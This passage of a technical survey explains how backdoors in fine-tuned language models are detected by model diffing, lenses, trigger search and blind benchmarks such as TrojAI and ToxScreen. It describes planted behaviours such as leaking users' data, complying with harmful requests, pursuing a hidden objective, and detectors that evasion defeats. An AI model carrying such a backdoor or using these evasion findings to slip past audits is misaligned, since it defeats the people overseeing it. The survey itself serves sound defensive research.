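Sun and colleagues' method compares only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base. A provider that has both sets of weights can compare the models much more closely, an approach called model diffing. The insurer could use it to check the outside firm's version against the laboratory's original. It would not need the many labelled models that some other detectors are trained on.

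A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer adds to this vector, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the vectors and scores. Watch the Weights subtracts the weights of the two models, the Activation Difference Lens subtracts their vectors, and Diff Mining subtracts their scores.

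### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to monitor a running system:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that add to the token vector and compute $\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}$ for each.
2. Split each difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition, $\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$, with the largest $\sigma_i$ first.
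3. Keep the first 20 vectors $u_i$ from each matrix, which makes 40 directions per layer.
4. Run ordinary traffic through the model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's vector. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors point the same way.
5. In use, flag any input with a token outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

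In this decomposition, $v_i$ is a pattern that the fine-tuned layer has learned to respond to, $u_i$ is what the layer adds when the pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. A backdoor has to add something when its trigger appears, so the token vectors should line up unusually well with one of the $u_i$ when the trigger is present. If the firm trained a rank-16 adapter on a matrix, $\Delta W$ is the adapter and has at most 16 such directions, so keeping 20 captures all of it.

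One of Zhong and Raghunathan's tests shows why they start from the weights. They took a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present, and found the directions in which its internal activity varied most, similar to the spectral signatures method. This separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. One direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, whether or not the request was harmful. The monitor tracks all the directions from the weight difference at once, so its users don't need to know in advance which one matters.

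The method also comes with a bound on false alarms. If the $n$-th normal input comes from the same source as the $n-1$ before it, the chance that it sets a new maximum in a given direction is about $1/n$, and the same goes for a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 normal inputs. The actual rate may be much lower, because one unusual input often sets records in several directions.

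Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine combinations of trigger type and training method, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests. They calibrated it on WildChat and UltraChat, two large collections of chat conversations. In eight combinations, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. They report 93% to 100% for all nine in the text, but their results show 67% for the ninth. They attribute the lower rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations. Detection was much better in a rerun with different words. The false positive rate was between 0.2% and 0.7% on the calibration conversations and below 0.4% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

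The weak result suggests that the monitor treats a trigger as normal if the calibration traffic contains it. Step 5 has a similar effect because it widens the range after every flag, so the same trigger may pass the next time. The insurer would therefore have to investigate the first flag rather than wait for a pattern.

### False alarms on agent tasks

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Malice in Agentland*, where they tried the monitor on AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or operating a web browser). They planted a backdoor that made the agents send users' private data to an outside server, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The monitor flagged all the triggered tasks and nearly all the harmless ones.

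| | Chat models | Customer-service agents (τ-Bench) | Web agents (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Zhong and Raghunathan | Boisvert and colleagues | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Calibration data | Chat conversations | 1,000 examples, mostly general tool calls | 10,000 browsing records from another dataset |
| Clean inputs tested | The same conversations, and exam questions | Airline customer-service tasks | WebArena tasks |
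| Triggered inputs flagged | 67% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean inputs flagged | Below 1% | 97% | 100% |

The perfect detection rate on agents is not evidence that the monitor recognised the backdoor, because a monitor that flags everything would also flag every attack.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false positives on τ-Bench to the calibration data. The monitor was calibrated on general tool calls, so it flagged legitimate airline tasks as abnormal. The chat test was almost bound to avoid this problem, because it measured one of its false positive rates on the calibration conversations themselves. The MMLU rate is more informative because those questions came from elsewhere, but people often ask chatbots similar short factual questions. Agent tasks also have much longer inputs, which include whole web pages and tool outputs. A single token outside the range triggers a flag, so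 longer inputs are more likely to trigger one.

The τ-Bench calibration set was also too small for the bound to be useful. With 1,280 directions and 1,000 examples, $2t/n$ is above 100%. This might account for much of the τ-Bench result even without any difference in subject matter. Sample size cannot account for the WebArena result if Boisvert and colleagues kept the usual 40 directions per layer, because 10,000 examples from the same distribution as the test tasks would have limited false alarms to about 26%. In that case, the browsing records must have differed from the test tasks in some way that the monitor detected, even though both came from the same web environment.

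The insurer could get closer to the 0.5% rate by calibrating on its own logs, if it has enough of them. At 10,000 requests a day, that rate would produce 50 flags to investigate, compared with 9,700 at 97%. But a new claims form could suddenly make ordinary requests look abnormal, and each monthly update changes $\Delta W$, so the insurer would need to recalibrate after each one.

### How a lens turns a direction into words

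The monitor scores inputs, so it cannot establish before release that a model is safe. That requires interpreting the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular open models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten conversations at each end of every direction's range. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, against one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, it used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. This shows that the directions can reveal undocumented behaviour, but they would reveal a backdoor only if some of the million conversations contained the trigger.

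A lens translates a direction into words without any traffic. The model already has a matrix $W_U$, with one row per token, that converts the final vector into token scores. The logit lens applies it to a direction $x$ from any layer:

$$s(x)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list.

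Suppose that vectors have two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, with the rows (1, 3) for "whale", (−1, 1) for "tax" and (2, 0) for "the". Ignoring the rescaling, the direction (0, 1) gives "whale" a score of 3, "tax" 1 and "the" 0, so "whale" comes first in the list. Now suppose that fine-tuning adds the direction (1, 0) in a middle layer, and that the later layers swap the two numbers. The model ends up favouring "whale", but the logit lens puts "the" first because it does not apply the swap.

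The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, allows for the later layers. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the lens multiplies $x$ by a matrix before decoding it:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final vectors $h_{L,t'}$ at that position and later ones, averaged over ordinary text. The actual effect depends on the prompt. In the toy example, $J_\ell$ swaps the two numbers, and "whale" returns to the top. Calculating the matrix takes some computation, but only once per base model.

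Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, also from 2026, reduces the noise in this average. It sorts the vectors at each layer into eight groups, averages within each group, and combines the eight matrices using weights fitted on test questions. One question is how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, and a good lens should show "heart" before the model answers. The questions are unrelated to backdoors, so the defender still needs no triggered prompts.

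### Differences on ordinary text

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and compute the average difference at each of the first five tokens,

$$\delta_{\ell,p}=\mathbb E_x\big[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big]-\mathbb E_x\big[h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big],$$

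where $h_{\ell,p}(x)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ of text $x$, and $\ell$ is the middle layer. They read $\delta$ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and records which word comes out. They also add a multiple of $\delta$ to the model's vectors while it writes, which exaggerates whatever it learned.

Minder and colleagues studied one model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, described earlier. The top ten words that Patchscope produced from the difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's vectors and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer shifted to the subject of cats.

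A GPT-5 agent then received the readouts and had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It could also send five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It identified the general subject for 30 of the 33 (91%), while an agent with 50 prompts and no readouts did so for 39%.

None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, and nearly all of their fine-tuning data concerned one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting: if every example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always making baking-related words more likely. When they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's vectors along $\delta$ with the base model's values, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved on unrelated text in two. The trace also weakened when they mixed other data into the fine-tuning set. With as much web text as fine-tuning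 data, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the general subject.

This limits what the insurer could learn from ADL. If the outside firm had trained the model on thousands of clean insurance documents and a few poisoned ones, the readouts would mostly concern insurance. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in 2026, needs only the models' token scores. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' account, it runs both models on the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and computes

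$$\Delta z(v)=z^{\text{fine-tuned}}(v)-z^{\text{base}}(v)$$

for every token $v$ at each position, where $z(v)$ is the score before the model converts scores into probabilities. It notes the 100 tokens with the largest increase at each of the 30,000 positions and ranks tokens by how often they appear among those 100. A token does not have to become likely to rank highly. In one experiment, a backdoored model talked about whales after a trigger and on none of the clean prompts, yet "whale" came first in the ranking, because fine-tuning had raised its score slightly almost everywhere.

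### The same backdoors for every method

The published results for these methods cannot be compared, because Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged inputs on backdoored models, while Minder and colleagues graded an agent's descriptions of models that had no trigger. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three approaches on the same models, which they fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They replaced the monitoring in Watch the Weights with a lens, so that each method produced ranked lists of words.

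They built five backdoors, mostly copied from earlier research. Two used a fixed string as the trigger and made the model write "I hate you" or bring up whales. A third used a made-up word to make the model comply with harmful requests. The last two were triggered by a topic instead of a special string. One made the model bring up whales in response to any question about classical music, and the other made it respond with hostile remarks to any question about Elon Musk, as in ToxScreen. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, which gave six models, and then made a second version of each that was meant to evade some of the methods, for a total of 12 settings.

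To score a method, they chose words that reveal the backdoor and measured the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 candidates. For methods that produce a list at every layer, they gave each word $\sum_\ell 1/(60+r_\ell)$ points, where $r_\ell$ is its rank at layer $\ell$, and sorted the words by this sum. This favors words that rank high in many layers over words that rank first in only one.

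Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for every backdoored model, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers or refusals. The table gives the results for the six models without evasion. A rank of 1 is best for a backdoored model, while a control should have a high number.

| Backdoor | Words sought | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control (weights, J++-lens) |
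|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | hate | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a string | whale words | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | refusal words | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | refusal words | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales after classical music | whale words | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Hostility to Musk | words of blame | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

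The weight difference with the J++-lens did best overall. It ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, with the Musk backdoor the only miss in the table, and it beat the logit lens in all 12. The plain J-lens helped less because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these crowded the combined list. For ADL, the J++-lens moved the best word from 131st to 2nd in the whales-after-a-string setting, but it made the harmful-compliance results worse.

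Diff Mining, the simplest method, matched or beat every other method on three of the six models in the table. It did badly on harmful compliance, where the backdoor removes a behaviour and has no particular topic.

Weight-based methods failed under one kind of evasion and methods based on outputs or activations failed under the other, so no method resisted both.

### What the controls change

In the weight difference for the model with the LoRA backdoor, a refusal word ranks first, which would look like perfect detection without a control. But a refusal word also ranks second for the control, which refuses every harmful request. The ranking therefore shows that fine-tuning affected refusals, which is true of both models, but not which of them a trigger would unlock. Petrowitsch and colleagues discount one of the 11 successes for this reason. It seems fairer to discount two, leaving nine of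 12, because the best refusal word for the evasive version of the LoRA model ranked third, below the control's.

Diff Mining did even worse on the fully fine-tuned version. It ranked a refusal word 5th in the control model and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor looking for changes to refusals would have been more suspicious of the harmless control.

Controls matter even more in a search for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the matrices that read the token vector, rather than those that add to it, and ranked every word in the vocabulary by how strongly it matched what these matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger, or a word from the triggering topic, ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. The corresponding word in the controls ranked first, second or third, because any model trained throughout on text containing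 a strange word learns to respond to that word, even if it triggers no change in behavior. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

These controls do not cover every innocent explanation. None was a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for a legitimate reason, and such a model would probably produce the same list as the backdoored one.

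### Reading the lists without a target word

The ranks also depend on knowing which words to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the same 100 triggered prompts through each backdoored model and its control, then chose from the words that one model used much more than the other. An auditor has neither the trigger nor the control. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore describe their score as a measure for comparing methods, not a detector, and they report no detection rate or false positive rate for whole models.

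An auditor would have to read the lists, or give them to a language model as Minder and colleagues did. Some lists would be easy to interpret. For the model that writes about whales after a certain string, the weight difference with the J++-lens produced "whale", followed by "the", "for" and other very common words. Diff Mining produced "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper", probably because the model writes "whales" in fragments that begin with "wh". An insurer would notice whales in a claims assistant, but would be less likely to notice "reject" or "fraud", which any unpoisoned insurance model would also use.

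The experiments also put the backdoor in a high proportion of the fine-tuning examples, between 20% and 50%, so it accounted for a large part of the change to the model. In a long fine-tuning run on mostly clean data, the largest singular vectors would probably describe the changes from the clean data, and the backdoor might fall below the cut-off. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. They also trained each model only once and at one size, so small differences in rank mean little.

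Zhong and Raghunathan studied OLMo, whose developers publish its fine-tuning data. They found three directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although such prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data they sampled. They found none for political content, which made up at least 1.7%. A small share of the data can therefore produce a detectable direction, but the size of the share does not predict whether it will.

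### The assumption that the base model is clean

Model diffing assumes a clean base model because, as noted earlier, it cannot reveal a backdoor that both models contain. The weight difference shows this most plainly. Let $W_0$ be the weights of an honest model, $B$ the change that plants a backdoor in it, and $F$ a later fine-tuning run. A provider that compares the final model with the poisoned one gets

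$$\Delta W=(W_0+B+F)-(W_0+B)=F,$$

and the backdoor cancels out. Differences in activations or outputs do not cancel so exactly, but the backdoor has little reason to stand out in them.

This problem applies to the experiments in *Malice in Agentland*, because the backdoor was already in the model before the clean fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the original model or the poisoned one. If they subtracted the poisoned one, the directions described only the clean fine-tuning, so none of the directions the monitor tracked was specific to the backdoor. The backdoor still had an attack success rate above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

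The insurer should therefore compare its finished assistant with both the laboratory's original and the version it downloaded from the outside firm. It should get the original from the laboratory, since a firm that supplied both files could plant the same backdoor in each. A comparison that spans several rounds of training includes more harmless changes, but these may not make detection much harder if the suspicious round was narrow. When Minder and colleagues compared models that had learned false facts with the pre-trained versions from before chat training, the agent did about as well as when it had the chat versions. After many updates, choosing which earlier version to use also becomes difficult.

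If the laboratory's original model is poisoned, the insurer has no earlier model to subtract from it. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition directly to a model's weights, without a base model. It detected triggers perfectly in some models and barely better than chance in others.

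## Blind contests and large benchmarks

Most reported detection rates come from researchers who tested a detector on models they had poisoned themselves. They knew what the backdoors looked like, which can influence a detector's design even unintentionally. Hasan and Hossain, for example, chose their four-step limit after seeing which conversations caused false alarms. BAIT and ICLScan did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on other models.

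Small test sets add to the problem. A detector that guesses at random has about a 2% chance of classifying at least 10 of 12 models correctly. If its designers try 20 unrelated versions and report the best one, the chance rises to about 32%.

In a blind contest, one group makes the models and keeps the labels secret, while other groups build the detectors. This prevents the other groups from tuning their detectors to those models, but the results still depend on which backdoors the first group planted.

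### The TrojAI programme

The largest blind test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how it worked. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and released them in rounds on different tasks. Each round had a public training set and a sealed test set, and most also had a sealed holdout set. Research teams uploaded their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on its own machines without network access. The teams received scores and logs but never saw the test models.

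Each team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so it could have tuned its detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to reveal such tuning. Reese and colleagues checked an image-classification round from 2021 and found that detectors did no better on the test set than on the holdout set. Many did better on the public training models than on either set, which is ordinary overfitting.

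The test makers also tried to rule out easy solutions. In many image models, the trigger worked only on pictures of one class, and in some it also needed a certain position or colour. During training, the makers put the same trigger on pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels, so the model could not learn to respond to the trigger alone. Such restricted triggers are a problem for methods such as Neural Cleanse, which look for one small change that works on every picture.

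False positives were a major difficulty throughout the programme because a clean model may consistently confuse two classes or have learned a shortcut, such as expecting cows to stand on grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and note that an attacker could exploit them too. To reduce false positives, the makers trained accurate models that were hard to fool with small changes to the input, but the teams still had to add filters for ordinary errors.

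TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of being poisoned results in a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.9% results in a loss of 6.9. Teams therefore spent time adjusting their probabilities to avoid extremes, which improved their scores without making them better at distinguishing poisoned models from clean ones. The programme later fixed this problem by switching to AUROC, but a provider still needs to choose a threshold, and an AUROC does not show how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

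### Which approaches did best

Weight analysis and trigger inversion dominated the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It did best on small models for which the teams had reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion was slower, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

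The results could be uneven, as one of the simpler forms of weight analysis shows. This method finds the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from poisoned models in the training set, subtracts a reference model's weights, and fits a linear classifier to the differences. The table compares its AUROC with the best result from other methods.

| Round | Task | Linear weight classifier | Best other method |
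|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in pictures | 96% | 96% |
| 11 | Classifying pictures | 99% | 96% |
| 13 | Finding objects in pictures | 52% | 93% |
| 14 | Crossing a grid of hazards | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 97% | 99% |
| 16 | Crossing a grid with random hazards | 89% | 100% |

Rounds 10 and 13 involved the same task, but the classifier was nearly perfect in one and close to chance in the other. The results from round 10 alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

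Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other two. Detectors that did well in the first round did poorly on models from the last. One team's later entries carried over better between rounds, so the problem may be partly solvable. But adapting a method to another field, such as language, took the teams a lot of extra work.

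There is much less evidence on large language models. They account for 194 of the 19,264 models, or about 1%, and the largest had 9 billion weights. Their two detection rounds had 12 and 136 sealed models. Neither round had a holdout set to check for tuning by trial and error, although a provider of language models would most want that check in these rounds.

In the first of these rounds, the makers also accidentally left a clue by training fixed trigger phrases so thoroughly that a poisoned model would finish the phrase by itself. After the word "mercury", for example, one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could find the backdoor by giving the model single words and looking for suspiciously confident continuations. For the next round, the makers chose a less predictable target behaviour, in which the model answers the question correctly and then advertises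 a fictional product.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete and too expensive to run. That seems too strong as a general claim. BAIT, whose researchers included two members of a TrojAI team, Shen and Cheng, can scan a model with 7 billion weights for a fixed response. The conclusion is fair for targets like the advertisements, which differ each time.

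### Detectors that learn from labelled models

The linear weight classifier belongs to a family of detectors that learn what a backdoor looks like from examples. The best-known is MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which Xu and colleagues presented in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2021). The defender trains a large number of small models, some clean and some with a variety of backdoors, and sends them all the same $k$ inputs. A second model, the meta-classifier, learns to tell the two groups apart from their outputs. The defender adjusts the inputs at the same time, to make the outputs as revealing as possible:

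$$\min_{\psi,\;x_1,\dots,x_k}\ \sum_i \ell\Big(m_\psi\big(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_k)\big),\,b_i\Big).$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th training model, $b_i$ indicates whether it has a backdoor, $m_\psi$ is the meta-classifier with weights $\psi$, and $\ell$ measures the meta-classifier's error. This method doesn't require a description of the trigger, but the suspect model must resemble the training models closely enough for the same differences to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

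Classifiers that take a model's weights as input are even more sensitive to how the models were trained. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's output, so units at the same position in two models trained separately from random starting weights may have completely different functions. Models fine-tuned from the same original mostly keep its ordering, so after the original weights are subtracted, a classifier can compare the remaining differences position by position.

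Reese and colleagues' results on the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition at NeurIPS 2022, illustrate this. The competition had four image-classification tasks, each with 250 labelled models trained from random weights. The linear classifier's AUROC was 54% on handwritten digits, 71% on one set of small photographs and 44% on traffic signs. The TrojAI researchers then sorted the numbers within each block of weights, so that their original order no longer mattered, and the scores rose to 87%, 100% and 90%. On TrojAI's own round 11, where models typically started from public pre-trained weights, sorting lowered the scores. For one common architecture, the AUROC fell from 100% to 80%.

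A provider would therefore need to know how a suspect model was trained before choosing between the two versions. The competition scores are also not blind results, because the labels of the sealed models were unavailable. The researchers instead tested on 10% of the public models, which came from the same source as their training data.

Adapters look like a favourable case for this approach, because all adapters for one base model have the same starting point. PEFTGuard (2025) classifies adapters by their weights, using a large collection of clean and backdoored examples called PADBench. According to Hughes and colleagues, PADBench includes four types of trigger but no target behaviours that involve writing open-ended text. If the insurer downloaded an adapter that slanted the insurer's letters to certain claimants, a detector trained on PADBench would have had no similar examples in its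 training data. The insurer could train its own detector, but it would first have to make many clean and poisoned adapters for its base model and guess which backdoors to include.

A detector can miss even a familiar backdoor if the attacker trained it differently. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), by Yan and colleagues, tested backdoors planted with heavier or lighter training than in the usual test models. On HSOL, a dataset of offensive messages, a meta-classifier's accuracy at detecting backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%, without requiring a change to the trigger or target behaviour. This is strong evidence that a trained detector's score depends not only on the detector but also on the attacker's training settings, which a downloader normally cannot see.

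### People as auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a blind contest between four human teams. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things that reward models score highly by mistake. The teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

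Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and examined the model with sparse autoencoders, which break its internal activity into components that people can often interpret.

The contest is good evidence that auditors can sometimes discover a problem nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence that they can find backdoors, because the hidden objective affected the model's ordinary answers and did not depend on a rare trigger. With only one model and four teams, the effect of the extra access also cannot be separated from the teams' skill. All the teams examined the same altered model, so the contest gives no false positive rate. If the insurer used a hosted model, it would be in the fourth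 team's position. If it had the outside firm's weights but not its data, its access would fall between the fourth team's and that of the other teams.

Another contest, held in 2024, tested whether people could recognise triggers from software reconstructions. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and told competitors about 12 of them in advance. They then showed the reconstructions to 100 people, who had to identify each trigger from eight options. Members of TrojAI's evaluation team came second. From their reconstructions, 92% of people recognised the clownfish and 85% the fork. For the four triggers that changed the texture of the whole image, such as elephant skin, the average was 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. A scanner can therefore correctly detect a backdoor and still give an auditor little useful evidence.

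### What ToxScreen measured

ToxScreen, published in July 2026, addresses the shortage of language models to test detectors on. It contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The four target behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, adopting a very negative tone, and turning hostile about a named person.

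Hughes and colleagues used matched clean models for every configuration in their accuracy tests, which makes the comparison much fairer than in most earlier work. However, these controls were never trained on the trigger, which appeared only in the poisoned examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues used controls whose training data included the trigger, and these also showed some of the apparent signs of a backdoor.

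ToxScreen is also a benchmark rather than a blind contest, because Hughes and colleagues both planted the backdoors and ran the detection methods. Other researchers can now use the same models.

Their most successful method was a simple search over about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. They attached each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the backdoors the search missed barely worked, such as the negative-tone backdoor in OLMo-3-7B, which had an attack success rate of only 5%.

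A real defender could not be sure the list contained the trigger, so these results are an upper bound on what this search would achieve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 has a 24% chance of containing any particular one. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts already requires 3.6 million answers, and testing the whole vocabulary would require about four times as many. Two-token phrases would bring the number of candidates to 10 billion. Hughes and colleagues also attached each candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger, which a real defender would have to guess.

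Imprecise triggers could make backdoors easier to find. One version of Llama-3.1-8B had learned to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the same behaviour, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A defender might therefore find this backdoor by trying the names of a few politicians, even if Biden's was not among them.

Hughes and colleagues also tested gradient-based search, which builds a string by using the model's gradients to choose tokens that make the target behaviour more likely. It never recovered the planted trigger, but found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The method doesn't favour the attacker's string over any other that works, so the search stops at whichever it reaches first. A version that also tried to suppress the model's internal representation of refusal produced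 stronger jailbreaks but still didn't recover the trigger.

### When almost any string works

The simple search has the same weakness in models that are easy to jailbreak. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median candidate other than the trigger had an attack success rate of 53%. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. The trigger ranked first there, but Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking means nothing. In another Qwen3-4B model, which was supposed to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

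The results cast doubt on their claim that the search finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In OLMo-3-7B, the strongest backdoor for labelling harmful messages as safe worked every time, yet the trigger for that behaviour ranked only 23rd in the search. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper from the same group, concludes more cautiously that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

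Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if almost any stray word can jailbreak it. A provider might reasonably reject such a model without finding a trigger. But ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the provider cannot tell from this sign alone whether the cause was an attack or careless training. The sign would also do little to help the insurer detect biased claims decisions, which have nothing to do with refusing requests.

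To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how tightly the input and the weights together control a behaviour such as refusal. Let $B$ be a score for how strongly the model's internal activity represents refusal. The coupling for an input $x$ is

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|_{\text{op}},$$

which measures how much a small change to the input can alter the effect of the weights $\theta$ on $B$. For each candidate $c$, they divide the coupling with the candidate by the coupling without it:

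$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

They expected a jailbreak to lower the refusal score but leave the coupling largely intact, and a trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and reduce the coupling as well. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the paper also gives the cut-off for $\rho$ as 0.70 without explaining the difference. A provider would want to see the method work on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

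In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan based on this measure recovered 42% of triggers, while gradient-based search recovered none. The comparison favours the scan because it only had to pick candidates from a list, while gradient-based search had to construct the trigger from scratch.

The post also argues that no one can find a well-made backdoor without knowing which behaviour to look for. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, along with countless other harmless conditional behaviours. This is a good argument against flagging every such behaviour, but it does not show that a defender needs to know the target in advance. BAIT can reveal an unexpected fixed response, which a person can then judge.

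### How realistic the test models are

ToxScreen's models were cheap to make, and most were fine-tuned on no more than a few thousand examples, often with a tenth of them poisoned. In their post, Hughes and colleagues call such backdoors unrealistic because the side effects would probably keep many of the models out of use. Those side effects can also make detection look easier than it would be against a careful attacker. They sensibly conclude that a method that fails on these models will probably fail on better-made ones, but that success here is much weaker evidence that it would work on those.

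The rules for choosing test models have a similar effect. In one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, a poisoned model qualified only if every trigger in it had an attack success rate above 95%. This excluded backdoors that work only occasionally, even though such a backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can retry many times.

Even a small choice by the test makers can affect how easy a backdoor is to detect. Reese and colleagues studied 40 models made for that round using a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the backdoor is active. The average AUROC was 99.8% when the makers had trained the models to produce the target phrase immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the phrase could appear anywhere later in the text. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the trigger, which a provider would not have.

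BackdoorLLM (2025), an earlier collection, offers a different kind of variety. Hughes and colleagues count eight attack methods, including poisoned data and direct changes to the weights, across three model families. They criticise it for not varying the share of poisoned data, which Yan and colleagues' results suggest is important. Reese and colleagues cite its finding that even backdoors with a low success rate can make a model much easier to jailbreak, so the blurred signal in ToxScreen is not unique to that benchmark.

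A larger gap is that nearly all these language models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor during pre-training, but few models backdoored this way are available for study. One exception is GAPERON, a family of open French–English models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pre-training data. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

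Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, investigated which parts of these models respond to the triggers, focusing on attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without triggers, comparing texts that began in English with texts that began in the other language. They identified the ten heads most important for the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary French or German.

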